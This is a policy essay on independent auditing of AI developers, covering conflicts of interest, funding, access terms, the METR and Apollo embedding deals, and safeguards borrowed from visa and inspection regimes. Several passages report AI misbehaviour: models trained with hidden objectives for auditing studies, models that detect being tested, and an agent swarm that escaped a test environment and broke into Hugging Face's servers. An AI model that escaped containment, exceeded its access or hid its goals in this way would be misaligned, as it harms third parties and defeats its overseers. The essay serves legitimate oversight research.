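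In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticizes a network in which the same wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asks whether the public would trust a similar arrangement for oil or tobacco companies. His argument is about how far people can reasonably trust such an evaluator, so it doesn't depend on showing that anyone changed a finding.

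The evidence on personal ties is firmer because it comes from METR itself. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw. METR also says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its need for good working relationships with developers influenced the design of the exercise, including an option for companies to drop out quietly, and made it slower to challenge redactions.

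METR's dependence on developers for access threatens its independence more directly than its donors' shares do. METR can do without a developer's money, but it needs access, which the developer is free to withdraw. Barnes has acknowledged that METR is "not immune from conflicting incentives", citing free access to models as one example. A different source of funding would not solve this problem unless the evaluator also had a right of access.

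Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, staff write down every potential conflict and what each person contributed, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read all of it would trust the assessment materially less. A commissioner can apply the same test to any audit team, but should have an outsider answer the question.

### Other ways to pay and choose

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and contracts to include standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also call for urgent work on alternatives to developers paying their auditors. The main options address different threats to independence, so most of them need to be combined.

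| Remedy | What it improves | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A levy on all developers, paid into a common fund | No single developer controls the auditor's fee | Developers may still choose the auditor or buy other services from it | Someone has to run the fund and keep developers from controlling it |
| Payment by an insurer | The payer loses money if the auditor misses a costly problem | Harm that the policy does not cover | Insurers need to understand a new kind of risk |
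| Assignment by a regulator | Developers cannot shop for leniency | Other business and personal ties | The regulator needs a list of competent auditors |
| Rotation | Auditors have less time to become friendly or complacent | Each new auditor may also want to please the developer | New auditors must learn the developer's systems |
| Cooling-off periods between jobs | Auditors have less reason to favour a past or future employer | Friendships and shares in the company | The field loses people with recent experience |

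Developers could fairly easily afford a levy. Anthropic's planned $1 billion comes to $200 million a year, which is more than METR raises even at its recent pace. Not all of that would go to evaluations, but the comparison suggests that raising the money would be easier than finding a trustworthy body to hold it and hire auditors. In Gujarat, the central pool held money the researchers had raised for the study, so the experiment did not test what happens when regulated companies pay into the pool and lobby over how the money is spent.

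Until such a body exists, a customer or insurer that wants an audit could ask the developer to put the full fee in escrow before work starts. The customer or insurer would then choose the auditor, and the escrow agent would pay the auditor for a completed report, whatever its conclusion. This arrangement covers only one audit, but it requires no new law.

Insurers have good reason to look for problems that could lead to claims, but only for losses up to the policy limit. If a policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident costs $1 billion or $100 billion, so it has little reason to pay for an audit of the larger risk. An insurer competing for a developer's business may also accept a weak audit to win the contract. Insurers may not cover the relevant risks at all, since some have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from their policies.

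Rotating auditors is most useful once they no longer depend on the developer for work. A commissioner can rotate individuals instead of whole firms, and replace half the team at a time so that someone still knows the systems. After the Enron scandal, three former heads of the US financial regulator spoke in favour of compulsory rotation for company auditors, but Congress did not adopt it.

### The price of strict rules in a small field

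Every exclusion makes it harder to find auditors who understand the work. Many of METR's staff have worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The large consultancies have commercial ties to developers. Anthropic counts Accenture, Deloitte and PwC among its partners and plans to train and certify 30,000 people at PwC. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before its deal with Anthropic. A rule against other significant business with the developer would exclude much of the workforce that is supposed to relieve the shortage of specialists.

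The earlier example gives a rough idea of the trade-off. The experienced auditor has a 75% chance of finding the faulty approval records, and the lightly trained auditor has a 36% chance. If a conflict of interest leads the experienced auditor to suppress half of their findings, the chance that the problem reaches the report falls to about 38%, roughly the same as with an honest, lightly trained auditor. If the experienced auditor suppresses only one finding in ten, the chance is still about 68%, and a rule that replaced them with the lightly trained auditor would do more harm than good.

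These figures probably overstate the value of an expert with a conflict of interest. Auditors are most tempted to leave out serious findings, because these could delay a release or upset a client. Readers will also trust a clean report more when it comes from an expert. Nobody has measured how often AI evaluators suppress findings, so whoever commissions the audit has to judge the risk by the size of the conflict. A friendship with one engineer is less worrying than a consulting contract worth many times the audit fee.

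Rules that apply to one developer at a time exclude fewer people than rules that cover all developers. Someone who left OpenAI last year could audit Anthropic, provided they no longer own OpenAI shares, since owning them would be a reason to be hard on a competitor. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves between developers and auditors in both directions. Barring auditors from joining a developer they have just audited reduces the supply of auditors less than barring all recent developer employees from auditing, because it keeps people in auditing.

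A commissioner can also use people with conflicts of interest without letting them control the conclusion. A former employee of the developer could explain how its release system works and suggest where to look, while someone with no ties to the company decides what to test and writes the findings. This works well for conformity checks, where an independent auditor with limited training can read the log and see whether the former employee was right. It works less well for adequacy judgements, because the auditor may have to take the former employee's word. The commissioner should therefore assign the few fully independent specialists it can find to adequacy judgements, and have others check signatures and release dates.

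## Giving the auditors access and powers to investigate

Even an honest and capable auditor can report only what they see. The developer often decides which records to hand over, which employees the auditor meets and what the auditor may publish. Whoever commissions the audit should settle these terms before it starts, because an auditor who meets a refusal halfway through has little bargaining power left.

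### What to ask for

Each kind of access can expose different faults, and some kinds are of little use to an auditor with limited training.

| Access | A fault it can expose | What a lightly trained auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The released model | It helps with hacking, although the developer claims it does not | Little without a specialist |
| Checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) | A dangerous habit appeared early, and later training only hid it | List the checkpoints and see which ones the developer tested |
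| Training data and training records | The developer rewarded behaviour it says it discourages | Little without a specialist |
| System logs | Staff used a version of the model before anyone had tested it | Compare versions and dates |
| Decision records, such as emails and minutes | An executive approved a release over the safety team's objection | List objections that nobody answered |
| Staff interviews | The team repeated a test until the model passed | Ask open questions and write down the answers |
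| Internal messages | Staff doubted a result that the company published | Search for agreed terms and show a specialist the results |
| Incident reports | The same safeguard failed several times | Count repeats and check whether promised repairs happened |

The claim being audited determines which of these the auditor needs. The logs, approval emails and some interviews would probably be enough to check the release rule, and months with the model would add almost nothing. Incident reports need particular care because they cover only what someone noticed and wrote up. An auditor can compare them with logs and messages from the same weeks to look for incidents that nobody reported.

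Access is much less useful if auditors can't follow up on what they find. If a contract grants access to internal messages, but one of the developer's employees runs the searches and hands over whatever seems relevant, the auditor depends on that employee's idea of relevance. An auditor who runs the searches can notice a name in one message and look up that person's other conversations. The contract should also let auditors keep copies and come back later. Auditors with limited training will need these two permissions most, since they may not realise they saw something important until a specialist reads their notes.

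### What an interview can add to the file

Suppose the safety team ran the hacking test four times. The model broke into the practice systems in the first three runs. Someone then shortened the time limit, and the model failed in the fourth. The team filed only the fourth result, and the executive signed it before the release.

An expert who sees only the file finds a completed test and a valid signature. The expert may think the time limit is short, but can't discover the three runs that are missing from the file.

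Now suppose a general auditor with little training interviews all 12 team members in private and asks each whether anyone ran the test more than once. Three of them know about the earlier runs. If each of the three has a 30% chance of mentioning the runs, and the auditor has a 70% chance of recognizing that they matter each time they are mentioned, the chance of finding the problem is 1 − (1 − 0.3 × 0.7)^3, or about 51%. These figures are invented, and the calculation is correct only if the three conversations are independent.

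An expert with a 90% chance of grasping the point would find the problem about 61% of the time in the same interviews. In this example, unrestricted interviews matter much more than expertise, but they are also easy to undermine. If a manager sits in and each employee's chance of speaking up falls to 5%, the general auditor's chance of success drops to about 10%. If the developer chooses the interviewees and leaves out the three who know about the problem, that chance drops to zero.

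Expertise matters more when a fault is visible in the file. For example, if the test record shows that the team switched off the model's software tools, an expert will probably notice, but a general auditor will learn of the problem only if an employee volunteers the information and explains why it matters.

Employees can also be mistaken or hold a grudge, and a lightly trained auditor may not be able to tell. The auditor should therefore treat an interview as a lead and ask for a record that would confirm what the employee said. In this case, the system that runs the tests should have a log, and an auditor who knows to ask for it can count the runs without any expertise.

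### Evidence that deeper access helps

The best-known experiment on this is the 2025 blind test discussed in an earlier section, from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective by training it to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training, even when a high score came from a flaw in the grading. They did this partly by adding invented documents about such flaws to the model's training data.

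Four teams had up to three days each to find the objective. Three found it, relying heavily on searches of the training data, where they came across the invented documents. The fourth team could only question the model and did not find the objective.

The restricted group had only one team, so the difference could partly reflect who was on that team. The exercise may also overstate the value of training data, since a real developer's data is unlikely to contain documents that point so directly to the problem.

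*AuditBench*, a larger study from 2026, suggests that auditors must also be able to use the access they are given. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and gave an automated investigator different sets of tools. The investigator did best when its tools only let it question the model. Tools for examining inner workings sometimes helped, but several tools that produced good clues on their own did not improve the investigator's results. Human auditors with limited training would probably have the same difficulty, so a commissioner who has to choose should ask for decision records and interviews before access to the model's inner workings.

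It also matters when auditors get access. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information for a task. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development.

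Apollo gives three more general reasons for earlier and wider access. A company's staff may use a model long before its release, so it can do harm before anyone outside tests it. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, told Axios that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, for example on whether its monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to a warning. Finally, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

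Apollo now does this kind of embedded work, so it gains if developers accept the argument. Its point about timing is still hard to dispute, because a test that begins after a break-in cannot prevent it. But earlier access would have helped only if an outsider had been examining that test environment and had the power to stop the test or warn someone who could stop it.

### PwC's assessments of Facebook

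Facebook's privacy assessments show that a large, well-qualified firm can miss a serious problem. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) finalised an order against Facebook, which it had accused of deceiving users about privacy. The order required Facebook to hire an outside professional to assess its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC.

PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively from February 2015 to February 2017. In December 2015, Facebook learned from press reports that an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected.

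PwC had plenty of trained staff, but its formal task was to examine management's own assertion about Facebook's controls. Facebook could pass that check even while an outside consultancy held its users' data.

The FTC changed the terms in 2019, when it also fined Facebook $5 billion. Under the new order, assessors must independently gather facts, take samples and run tests, and may not rely primarily on what management asserts. The FTC can also approve and remove the assessor. These changes mostly concern powers and independence, which suggests the FTC did not see a lack of professional training as the main weakness. However, an assessor with those powers might still have missed the Cambridge Analytica problem in 2015.

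### How the terms for AI evaluators changed

Outside evaluators used to accept restrictive terms. When METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tested the open model gpt-oss-120b for misuse, OpenAI issued guidelines on which recommendations were in scope, and a non-disclosure agreement required METR to submit its public post for OpenAI's approval. METR still made 17 recommendations, so the narrow access was of some use.

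METR obtained better terms for its Frontier Risk Report, which covers four weeks in February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, but had no right to approve the public report.

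The public report states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. This tells readers much more than silent redaction would. However, METR alone decided what counted as important, and it acknowledges that the companies removed some interesting supporting details without notice in the text. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. The lack of a ranking in the report is therefore not evidence that the four companies are equally safe.

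In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic said they would be able to observe models during training, follow decisions about those models and speak directly to staff, but noted that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. The two companies then agreed quite different terms with evaluators. The table draws on Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* for Anthropic, and on Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* for OpenAI.

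| Arrangement | Access | Main limits | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Material for a narrow investigation | One topic, which for SecureBio is chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information | Less than an employee's access | Needs no approval; Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can dispute in public |
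| Anthropic, third tier (six METR staff) | Company computers, office space and internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | No customer data or legally privileged material, and generally no details of model architecture | Similar to the second tier |
| OpenAI, November agreements (Apollo, Goodfire, METR, Transluce) | Whatever OpenAI agrees each assessment needs, such as checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems | For Apollo, agreed claims, models and periods, and pre-approved staff | Assessors publish after OpenAI removes confidential information |

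#### Anthropic and METR

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Anthropic's employees may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

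Anthropic does not normally share details of its model architecture with evaluators, who may also work for its competitors, because it fears leaks. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, if the matter is important enough. METR's other researchers cannot see the embedded team's work, even if they collaborate with Anthropic on something else. This protects Anthropic's secrets but makes it harder for the team's METR colleagues to check its findings.

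Wide access also gives a team of six more material than it can read. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expects the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents while also designing its own tests. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he advises readers to treat the findings as results from a pilot. That seems fair, and it gives METR a reason to publish which parts of the company it did not examine.

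#### OpenAI and its four assessors

OpenAI's agreements give auditors a wide range of material, but for narrower questions. Apollo has six people and four months to assess four claims, including that training did not reward models for working covertly against their developers. METR may set its own priorities, but only within the training run selected for the assessment.

Apollo's access to OpenAI employees is more restricted than METR's access to Anthropic employees. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any other employee who approaches it.

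Apollo also can't publish information based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. In the example of the four test runs, Apollo couldn't publish a finding based only on an engineer's remark. It would have to find the run log or ask OpenAI to confirm the remark. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusion.

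Attestation should prevent false alarms caused by misunderstood conversations, and it puts the company on record. But asking the company to confirm a remark may reveal who made it, especially if only a few people were allowed to talk to the assessors. Employees who foresee this will be more careful about what they say.

Critics said the agreements gave the assessors far less than the promised employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said the scopes were very narrow, only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but also thought the terms broke the promise.

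OpenAI's Lama Ahmad replied that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for key safety claims. A spokesperson added that there are no standards for embedded evaluation and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI also says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not pre-approved, and that assessors have a way to get company statements about things they learn informally.

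OpenAI has a reasonable case for organising assessments around claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) itself proposes this design. But a list of claims doesn't cover problems that nobody thought to write a claim about, and assessors are more likely to hear about those from staff. A team with limited training could cope quite well with OpenAI's narrow scopes, but might struggle if given six desks and free access to the company. The limits on interviews would hurt such a team more than they hurt Apollo, because the team has fewer other ways to find problems.

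### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI let METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, examine internal records for that investigation, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators.

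Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was really dismissed for warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

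OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described in their public letter. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that it had never dismissed anyone for that. The full statement, in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, gives no details of the breach. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said OpenAI accused the researchers of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that.

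Outsiders cannot settle this dispute from the public statements. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to stop working with METR, but METR was among the four assessors OpenAI signed in November. They also feared that former colleagues would become afraid to speak. That could happen whichever account is true, because employees who don't know what they are allowed to say will probably say much less than the rules allow.

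A commissioner can reduce this uncertainty by having the developer list in writing, before the audit, what staff may and must not tell the auditor. The list should name the person who decides doubtful cases and require their answers in writing. If the developer later removes one of the auditor's contacts, the auditor should record the removal and ask to interview the contact.

### Secrets on both sides

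Developers have reason to worry about the security of information that auditors take away. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An auditor who holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target, and a newly registered audit firm may have weaker security than METR.

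Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, call for mutual privacy, in which evaluators can also keep things from the developer, such as test questions that it must not see in advance. In an audit of records, the auditor likewise needs to keep its choice of files and any seeded faults secret from the developer.

Having the auditor work on the developer's premises and computers makes leaks less likely but may let the developer watch what the auditor does. Staff who can see the auditor's searches and which files the auditor opens can guess which problem the auditor suspects. The contract should limit who may read the records of this activity, for example to two security staff who may look only if they suspect a leak. The auditor should keep working notes off the developer's premises and computers.

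### When the developer says no

Some developers will refuse some requests, whatever the contract says. An auditor can then draw an adverse inference, treating the refusal as evidence that the withheld material is unfavourable. US law goes further with medicines. Since 2012 it has treated a drug as adulterated if the factory delays, denies or limits an inspection, so a company gains nothing by keeping inspectors out.

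How much an auditor can learn from a refusal depends on how often developers without a problem also refuse. Suppose the chance of a problem is 20%, and a developer refuses access to a record 60% of the time if it has a problem and 15% of the time if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, a refusal then raises the chance of a problem to 50%. But if confidentiality leads developers without a problem to refuse 50% of the time, a refusal raises it only to about 23%.

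The commissioner can make refusals more informative by removing the innocent reasons for them. The auditor could offer to read the record on site, accept a copy with names and technical secrets blacked out, or let a specialist whom both sides trust read it and answer one question. A developer that rejects every option gives stronger evidence against itself than one that rejects a single broad request. The contract should require the auditor to report the claim in such a case as unconfirmed, not as false, since even a 50% chance of a problem is far from proof.

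The power to document refused requests suits auditors with limited training because it takes little judgement to use. They only have to write down what they requested, when, who refused and why. A junior auditor doesn't need to win an argument with a senior engineer about whether a record matters.

Protecting staff who talk to auditors helps when a developer withholds documents. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews. A contract can add that the developer will not punish anyone for an honest answer within the agreed limits, and that an outside arbitrator will review any dismissal of an interviewee within a year of the interview. The developer could still dismiss someone for a real leak, but would have to show the arbitrator its evidence.

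Anonymity often reassures interviewees more than a promise of protection does. If the auditor interviews all 12 members of a team, the developer can't easily tell who mentioned earlier test runs, but it could probably guess if it had approved only two people for interview. The auditor should therefore interview more people than the audit needs and keep all the interviews to a similar length.

Auditors also need the right to publish the limits of their work. METR's October proposal included disclosing access limits and redactions, and both of Apollo's planned reports on OpenAI will list questions Apollo could not assess. The Frontier Risk Report's terms were weaker because companies could drop out quietly.

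Auditors can make a statement of limits useful by naming the claim that each refusal kept them from confirming. For the hacking test, an auditor could write, "The developer refused our request for the log of all test runs, so we could not confirm that the team filed every result." "The developer restricted some access" is less useful because it could describe almost any audit.

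## Working with lightly trained staff: safeguards from consular and inspection practice

US consular officers take a six-week basic course and then decide millions of visa applications a year, often after a conversation of a few minutes. Applications peaked at about 13.4 million in the 2016 fiscal year, according to GAO figures reported by HSToday, a security news site. The officers' decisions are usable because each one is narrow and other people check parts of it. Inspectors of exports, employers and nuclear plants use similar safeguards, with mixed results.

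### How a visa officer reaches a decision

US law presumes that a student applying for a visa wants to settle in the United States until the student satisfies the officer otherwise. Officers therefore don't have to prove that an applicant is lying. They can refuse on doubt, as long as the doubt is about the applicant's own circumstances and not a profile such as "young" or "single", according to *9 FAM 403.10 NIV Refusals* (2025), a chapter on temporary visas in the State Department's manual.

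Before the interview, software compares the student's name and photograph with government records. GAO's *Border Security* (2012) describes a newer search tool that found 17 other applicants using the same US phone number as one applicant. An officer could read all 18 applications without noticing the shared number.

At the interview, the officer asks about the student's plans. An officer in New Delhi told GAO that fraud may be present if a student who scored 105 on the English exam can't answer questions in English. An officer can make this check without knowing how candidates cheat on the exam.

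If the officer needs more evidence, the manual provides for a refusal that the student can overcome by supplying the evidence within a year, without paying again. If the officer has asked the State Department for an opinion, they cannot issue the visa until the opinion arrives.

The officer can also refer the case to the embassy's fraud unit, where local staff know the language and can telephone a school or visit an employer. In July 2012, the State Department told officers to refer a case whenever the unit would have to use its resources to verify something, or when the officer could not do a necessary check, such as confirming a job. This rule depends on what needs checking, so officers can follow it even if they don't know what a typical fraud looks like.

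In 2010, consular officers issued 6.9 million visas and referred about 74,000 applications to fraud units, which confirmed fraud in about 16,000, or 22%. These figures don't show how much fraud officers missed, because the units did not investigate the other applications.

Consular supervisors used to review every refusal but only spot-check approvals, until the State Department's *Visas* (2006) extended the formal review to issued visas. A supervisor who reads only refusals can find honest applicants whom an officer turned away, but not fraudulent ones whom the officer approved. Under the State Department's *9 FAM 403.9 NIV Issuances* (2018), supervisors had to review at least 10% of issued visas, and at least 50% of those issued by a new officer in the first month. They were supposed to do this on the same day if possible, and usually had to interview the applicant again before overturning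 an approval because of doubts.

Finally, embassies check what visa holders did later. In a validation study, staff take a sample of issued visas and count how many holders left the United States on time, overstayed or never travelled. GAO reported that each embassy or consulate had to do at least two such studies a year. The studies show who overstayed, but not who lied on the application and then went home on time.

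### The cost of refusing on doubt

A weak judgement is much more useful when an officer can refuse on doubt. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants would overstay. After short interviews, an officer doubts 70 of those 100, but also 180 of the 900 who would go home on time. Refusing all 250 cuts the overstay rate among those admitted from 10% to 4% (30 of 750), but 72% of the refusals are mistakes.

These figures are invented, but real refusal rates can be high. The State Department's *Adjusted Refusal Rate* shows that in the 2025 fiscal year, officers refused about 58% of visitor visa applicants from Uganda and 2% of those from the United Arab Emirates. In June 2026, the American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA, 2026) asked about refusals that followed only one or two questions.

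Applicants suffer most of the harm from these mistakes. They can apply again but have no formal appeal. ACUS, a federal body that advises on government procedure, noted in 1989 that only a senior colleague or, on points of law, the State Department's Visa Office could review a refusal. It added that courts almost always declined to review refusals.

An AI auditor usually can't refuse anything, and a developer that makes ten releases a year would strongly resist a process that wrongly stopped two of them. But the auditor can report a claim as unconfirmed, just as when the developer refuses a request for access, and a hospital may then decide not to buy the model. The commissioner can also put the burden of proof on the developer by writing into the contract that each claim counts as unconfirmed until the developer produces the agreed evidence. This works for signatures and logs, where both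 sides can agree in advance what evidence is enough. For adequacy judgements, a cautious auditor could keep asking for more evidence, so a specialist should decide when to stop.

### What reviews of the visa system found

GAO's reviews show that these safeguards weaken easily when inexperienced people run them. In February 2005, GAO found first-tour officers staffing the visa sections at critical embassies and consulates in Saudi Arabia and Egypt, with no permanent mid-level visa chief to guide them. Such vacancies undermine any requirement for supervisors to review half of a new officer's approvals.

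The fraud units had similar problems. GAO's *Border Security* (2005), a review of misconduct by visa staff, noted that the State Department generally staffed these units with part-time consular officers. Seven years later, GAO found that at 180 of the 222 embassies and consulates that issued visas, the fraud prevention manager was an entry-level officer or one of unspecified grade. At 186, the job was part-time or rotational, and rotational managers typically moved on after six months. The State Department said this gave managers flexibility and officers varied experience. It also meant that officers often referred difficult cases to someone about as new as they were.

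The State Department offered advanced courses on fraud but neither required these managers to take them nor recorded whether they had. Four of the five managers GAO met had no training in the new search tool, although the recorded lesson lasted about half an hour. Two of the five did not know what help they could get from a centre in Kentucky that checked applications for fraud. Both gaps in training were small, and a short checklist before each posting would probably have filled them.

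Workload was a separate problem. In 2011, the seven people in Santo Domingo's fraud unit had 7,879 suspected cases, or 1,126 each, more than four per working day. Fraud staff in New Delhi had 205 each. The department assigned these staff according to total visa workload and other factors, not the number of fraud cases. Better training would not have given the Santo Domingo unit time to visit many employers.

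The department accepted GAO's recommendations. By August 2014, 85% of full-time fraud managers had taken the main course, according to GAO's follow-up notes. That figure excludes the part-time and rotational managers, who held the job at most embassies and consulates in 2012. A 2018 GAO report on how officers decide applications found that more than 90% of the 2.8 million refusals in the 2017 fiscal year were because applicants did not qualify for the visa, according to HSToday. This finding gives little indication of whether fraud training had improved.

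An AI audit firm could easily repeat these mistakes. If its general auditors refer problems to a "specialist desk" that junior staff cover in rotation, the referrals won't add much expertise. Whoever commissions the audit should ask who will answer the referrals and how many each person is already handling.

### Checks on exported technology

Checks on exported technology resemble an AI audit more than visa interviews do, because the inspector visits an organisation to see whether it is keeping a promise about a technical product. The US Commerce Department licenses exports of dual-use items, which have civilian and military uses. It often attaches conditions, such as requiring the buyer to use a chemical only to make medicines. Commerce agents or embassy staff later visit some buyers.

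GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) examined these visits in countries that worried the US government, such as China, India and Russia. Between 2000 and 2002, Commerce approved 7,680 licences for these countries and checked 428 of them, about 6%. Inspectors rated 82% of the checks favourable, meaning the item was where it should be and the buyer was using it as stated.

In 62 checks, more than one in six of those rated favourable, the inspectors gave that rating without seeing the item. At one Russian company, all but one of the thermal cameras in a shipment were out in the field, so the agents took the company's word. Commerce already had a rating of "limited" for checks that could not account for a whole shipment, and "inconclusive" for checks that inspectors could not complete. The agents could have used one of these without knowing more about cameras. A rule against favourable ratings for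 unseen items would have helped, as would a supervisor who compared ratings with trip reports.

Checking some license conditions did require technical knowledge. More than three-quarters of the agents who answered GAO's survey had no training in fields such as electronics and telecommunications, which accounted for 89% of the checks. In one case, Commerce trained a team of engineers for a day on chip-making machines and sent them to China, where they confirmed that the company was obeying the conditions. A day was enough because they were already engineers. Commerce then introduced one-day training for its agents on the items they were about to inspect. This may help them identify a machine, but it probably won't teach them to judge what the machine is making.

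The agents could make arrests and serve warrants in the United States, but they could not conduct investigations during checks abroad, and China limited the number of visits. Even a well-founded bad rating had little effect. A senior official described such a rating to GAO as the opinion of two individuals, and Commerce officials said that no closed enforcement case had begun with one of these checks.

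The companies often did not know what they had promised. Only 5 of the 25 companies GAO visited had a copy of the licence conditions. One Indian company produced its sales contract instead, believing this was what "conditions" meant. An AI auditor should therefore start by asking the people who do the work to show the rule they follow. If the safety team has an old version of the release rule, the auditor can record a finding within minutes.

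AI chips now pose the same problem on a larger scale. In March 2026, US prosecutors alleged that people diverting AI servers to China had set out dummy machines to deceive auditors. Counting the servers would not expose the dummies, but switching on a few at random probably would. Trying to release a dummy model without a signature, as suggested earlier, is the same kind of check.

### Visits to employers of H-1B workers

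H-1B visas allow US employers to hire foreign specialists temporarily. The US immigration agency, USCIS, sends officers to check whether these workers really have the jobs and pay that their employers described. *USCIS Needs a Better Approach to Verify H-1B Visa Participants* (2017), a review by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, concluded that the visits gave only minimal assurance.

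From 2014 to 2016, the agency made about 7,200 random visits a year, covering roughly 3% of approved petitions. Its training material described the job as "low-level verification, NOT fraud detection work", although the agency had told Congress that the visits could detect fraud schemes. Officers were not trained to recognize forged documents. More than half of them left in each of the last two years, so few had time to learn on the job.

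The inspector general's staff accompanied officers on 26 visits and found that they worked in very different ways. Some officers did not look at the worker's desk or check what the worker did. At one location, officers asked the employer to email the documents later, which would give a dishonest employer time to alter them. The agency's written procedure allowed this, so the instructions were at fault as much as the officers' training.

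The way the agency chose whom to visit hid other problems. It excluded about 61% of approved petitions from random selection, including all amended ones. The remaining petitions had an equal chance of being selected, whatever the employer's record. At two IT consulting firms, officers could not verify the petition in 14% and 16% of visits, compared with 2% and 3% at a financial institution and a manufacturer. The agency kept approving thousands of petitions from the IT firms because the staff who decided new petitions did not consider the results of earlier visits. An AI auditor who samples only public releases would make a similar mistake, since models that staff use internally would never be selected.

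The officers found many problems. They could not verify 2,331 petitions over the three years, but 996 of the workers concerned still had an active approval in April 2017. When the agency revoked an approval, it did so an average of 339 days after the referral. It acted mostly in simple cases where the company did not employ the worker, and revoked only 29% of petitions with other faults, such as wrong pay or duties. In two of three cases that the inspector general followed up, staff had sent the files to storage before anyone reviewed them.

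The officers needed better training to recognise forgeries and more power to deal with employers, who took part voluntarily. But neither would have made anyone act on a file in storage. The agency measured its programme by the number of visits and how quickly officers wrote their reports, and had no deadline for acting on what they found. The contract for an AI audit should therefore set a deadline for the developer to answer each finding, and the final report should list those still open.

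### Routines from nuclear inspection

Nuclear inspectors train for much longer than consular officers, but some of their routines don't depend on that training. The IAEA, which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, sometimes sends inspectors at random and at short notice. Inspectors commonly work in teams of two or more, bring their own instruments, and send some samples to the agency's laboratories.

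Inspectors also match the method to the size of the fault they are looking for. Counting and a quick measurement will show that a container is missing or empty. Detecting the removal of half its contents takes a better measurement, and detecting small losses spread over many containers takes a very precise one. Inspectors use the quick methods on many items and the precise ones on a few. In an AI audit covering twelve releases, general staff could likewise check that each has a test record, an engineer could compare the settings in six of them, and a specialist could repeat the test for one or two.

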